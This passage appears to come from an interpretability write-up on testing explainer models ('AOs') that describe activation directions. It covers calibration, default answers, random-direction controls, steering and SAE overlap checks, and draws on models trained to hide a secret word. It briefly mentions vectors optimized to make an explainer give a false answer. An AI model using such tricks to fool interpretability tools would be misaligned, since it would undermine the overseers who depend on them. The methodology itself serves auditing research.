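| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the AO writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" from five confidence labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

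The written number gave no useful signal. One AO wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The last method, which made the AOs choose from the list, also raised their accuracy from 22–43% with free writing to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The AOs wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question, or wrote nothing. On those samples, choosing from the list gave the right word in a third to a half of cases, so the AOs had often received information that was missing from their free answers.

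For an unlisted direction, we don't have a list that is sure to contain the right answer. We could make one from the descriptions of other directions, but the probabilities over any list add up to 1, so some entry would look likely even for a random vector. Agreement among samples needs no list and was the best calibrated of the free-text measures in these tests. But every vector in the tests came from a model with a secret word to find, so the calibration may not hold for vectors with no right answer.

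As noted earlier, samples can also agree because the explainer repeats a default answer. If it writes "recipe" 90% of the time when the vector is uninformative, about 18 of 20 samples will agree even though the vector contributed nothing. More samples would only measure that 90% more precisely. A second explainer might not help much if both started from the same model and learned from similar texts, since they might share default answers.

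The solution is to compare agreement on this vector with agreement on random vectors. In the first row of this invented example, agreement is high but means almost nothing.

| Answer | Samples for this direction | Samples for 200 covariance-matched random directions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recipe" | 18 of 20 | 3,400 of 4,000 | Almost certainly a default answer |
| "Event horizon" | 8 of 20 | 2 of 4,000 | The answer depends on the vector |

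The second row doesn't show that "event horizon" is correct. An explainer could consistently give the wrong description of a direction, as in the experiment where a researcher optimized vectors to make an AO answer "Bird".

### In what order should one run the tests?

It makes sense to start with the test that needs the fewest resources, and to settle on a description before seeing any results. Otherwise a researcher could keep rewording the description until it passed.

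1. Sample 20 descriptions of the direction and of a few hundred covariance-matched random directions, and discard answers that are common for both.
2. Have a judge make 100 forced choices on new text, with the direction's own description and with swapped ones.
3. Give both kinds of random direction the same test, using the explainer's descriptions of them.
4. Choose the steering strength on unrelated prompts, steer with the direction and its reverse, and have a judge match the description to the resulting texts. Include swapped descriptions and many random directions here too.

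A failure on text is no reason to skip steering, since the description may concern the output, as with the reputation feature.

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The description is common for random directions too | It is a default answer, and the direction itself remains untested |
| No better than swapped descriptions, on text or steering | The description is wrong or too general, but the direction may still mean something |
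| Better than swapped descriptions on text, no better than random directions, no success with steering | The description is true of the texts, but the direction shows no sign of a special role |
| Better than all controls on text, no success with steering | The direction tracks a property, but the model may not use it, or the strength may be wrong |
| Success with steering only | The description fits the direction's effect but not the texts that activate it |
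| Success on both | The description is accurate as far as it goes, but may omit other meanings or belong to an overlapping direction |

Removing the overlap tests the last possibility. Suppose the direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its nearest labeled feature f. The vector v − 0.3f is perpendicular to f and keeps 95% of the original length. If steering with it no longer has the predicted effect, the description probably belongs to f, which was already in the dictionary. If the effect remains, and persists when the same check is done with the next nearest features and with f's neighbors in other SAEs, the description is more likely to be about something the dictionary missed.
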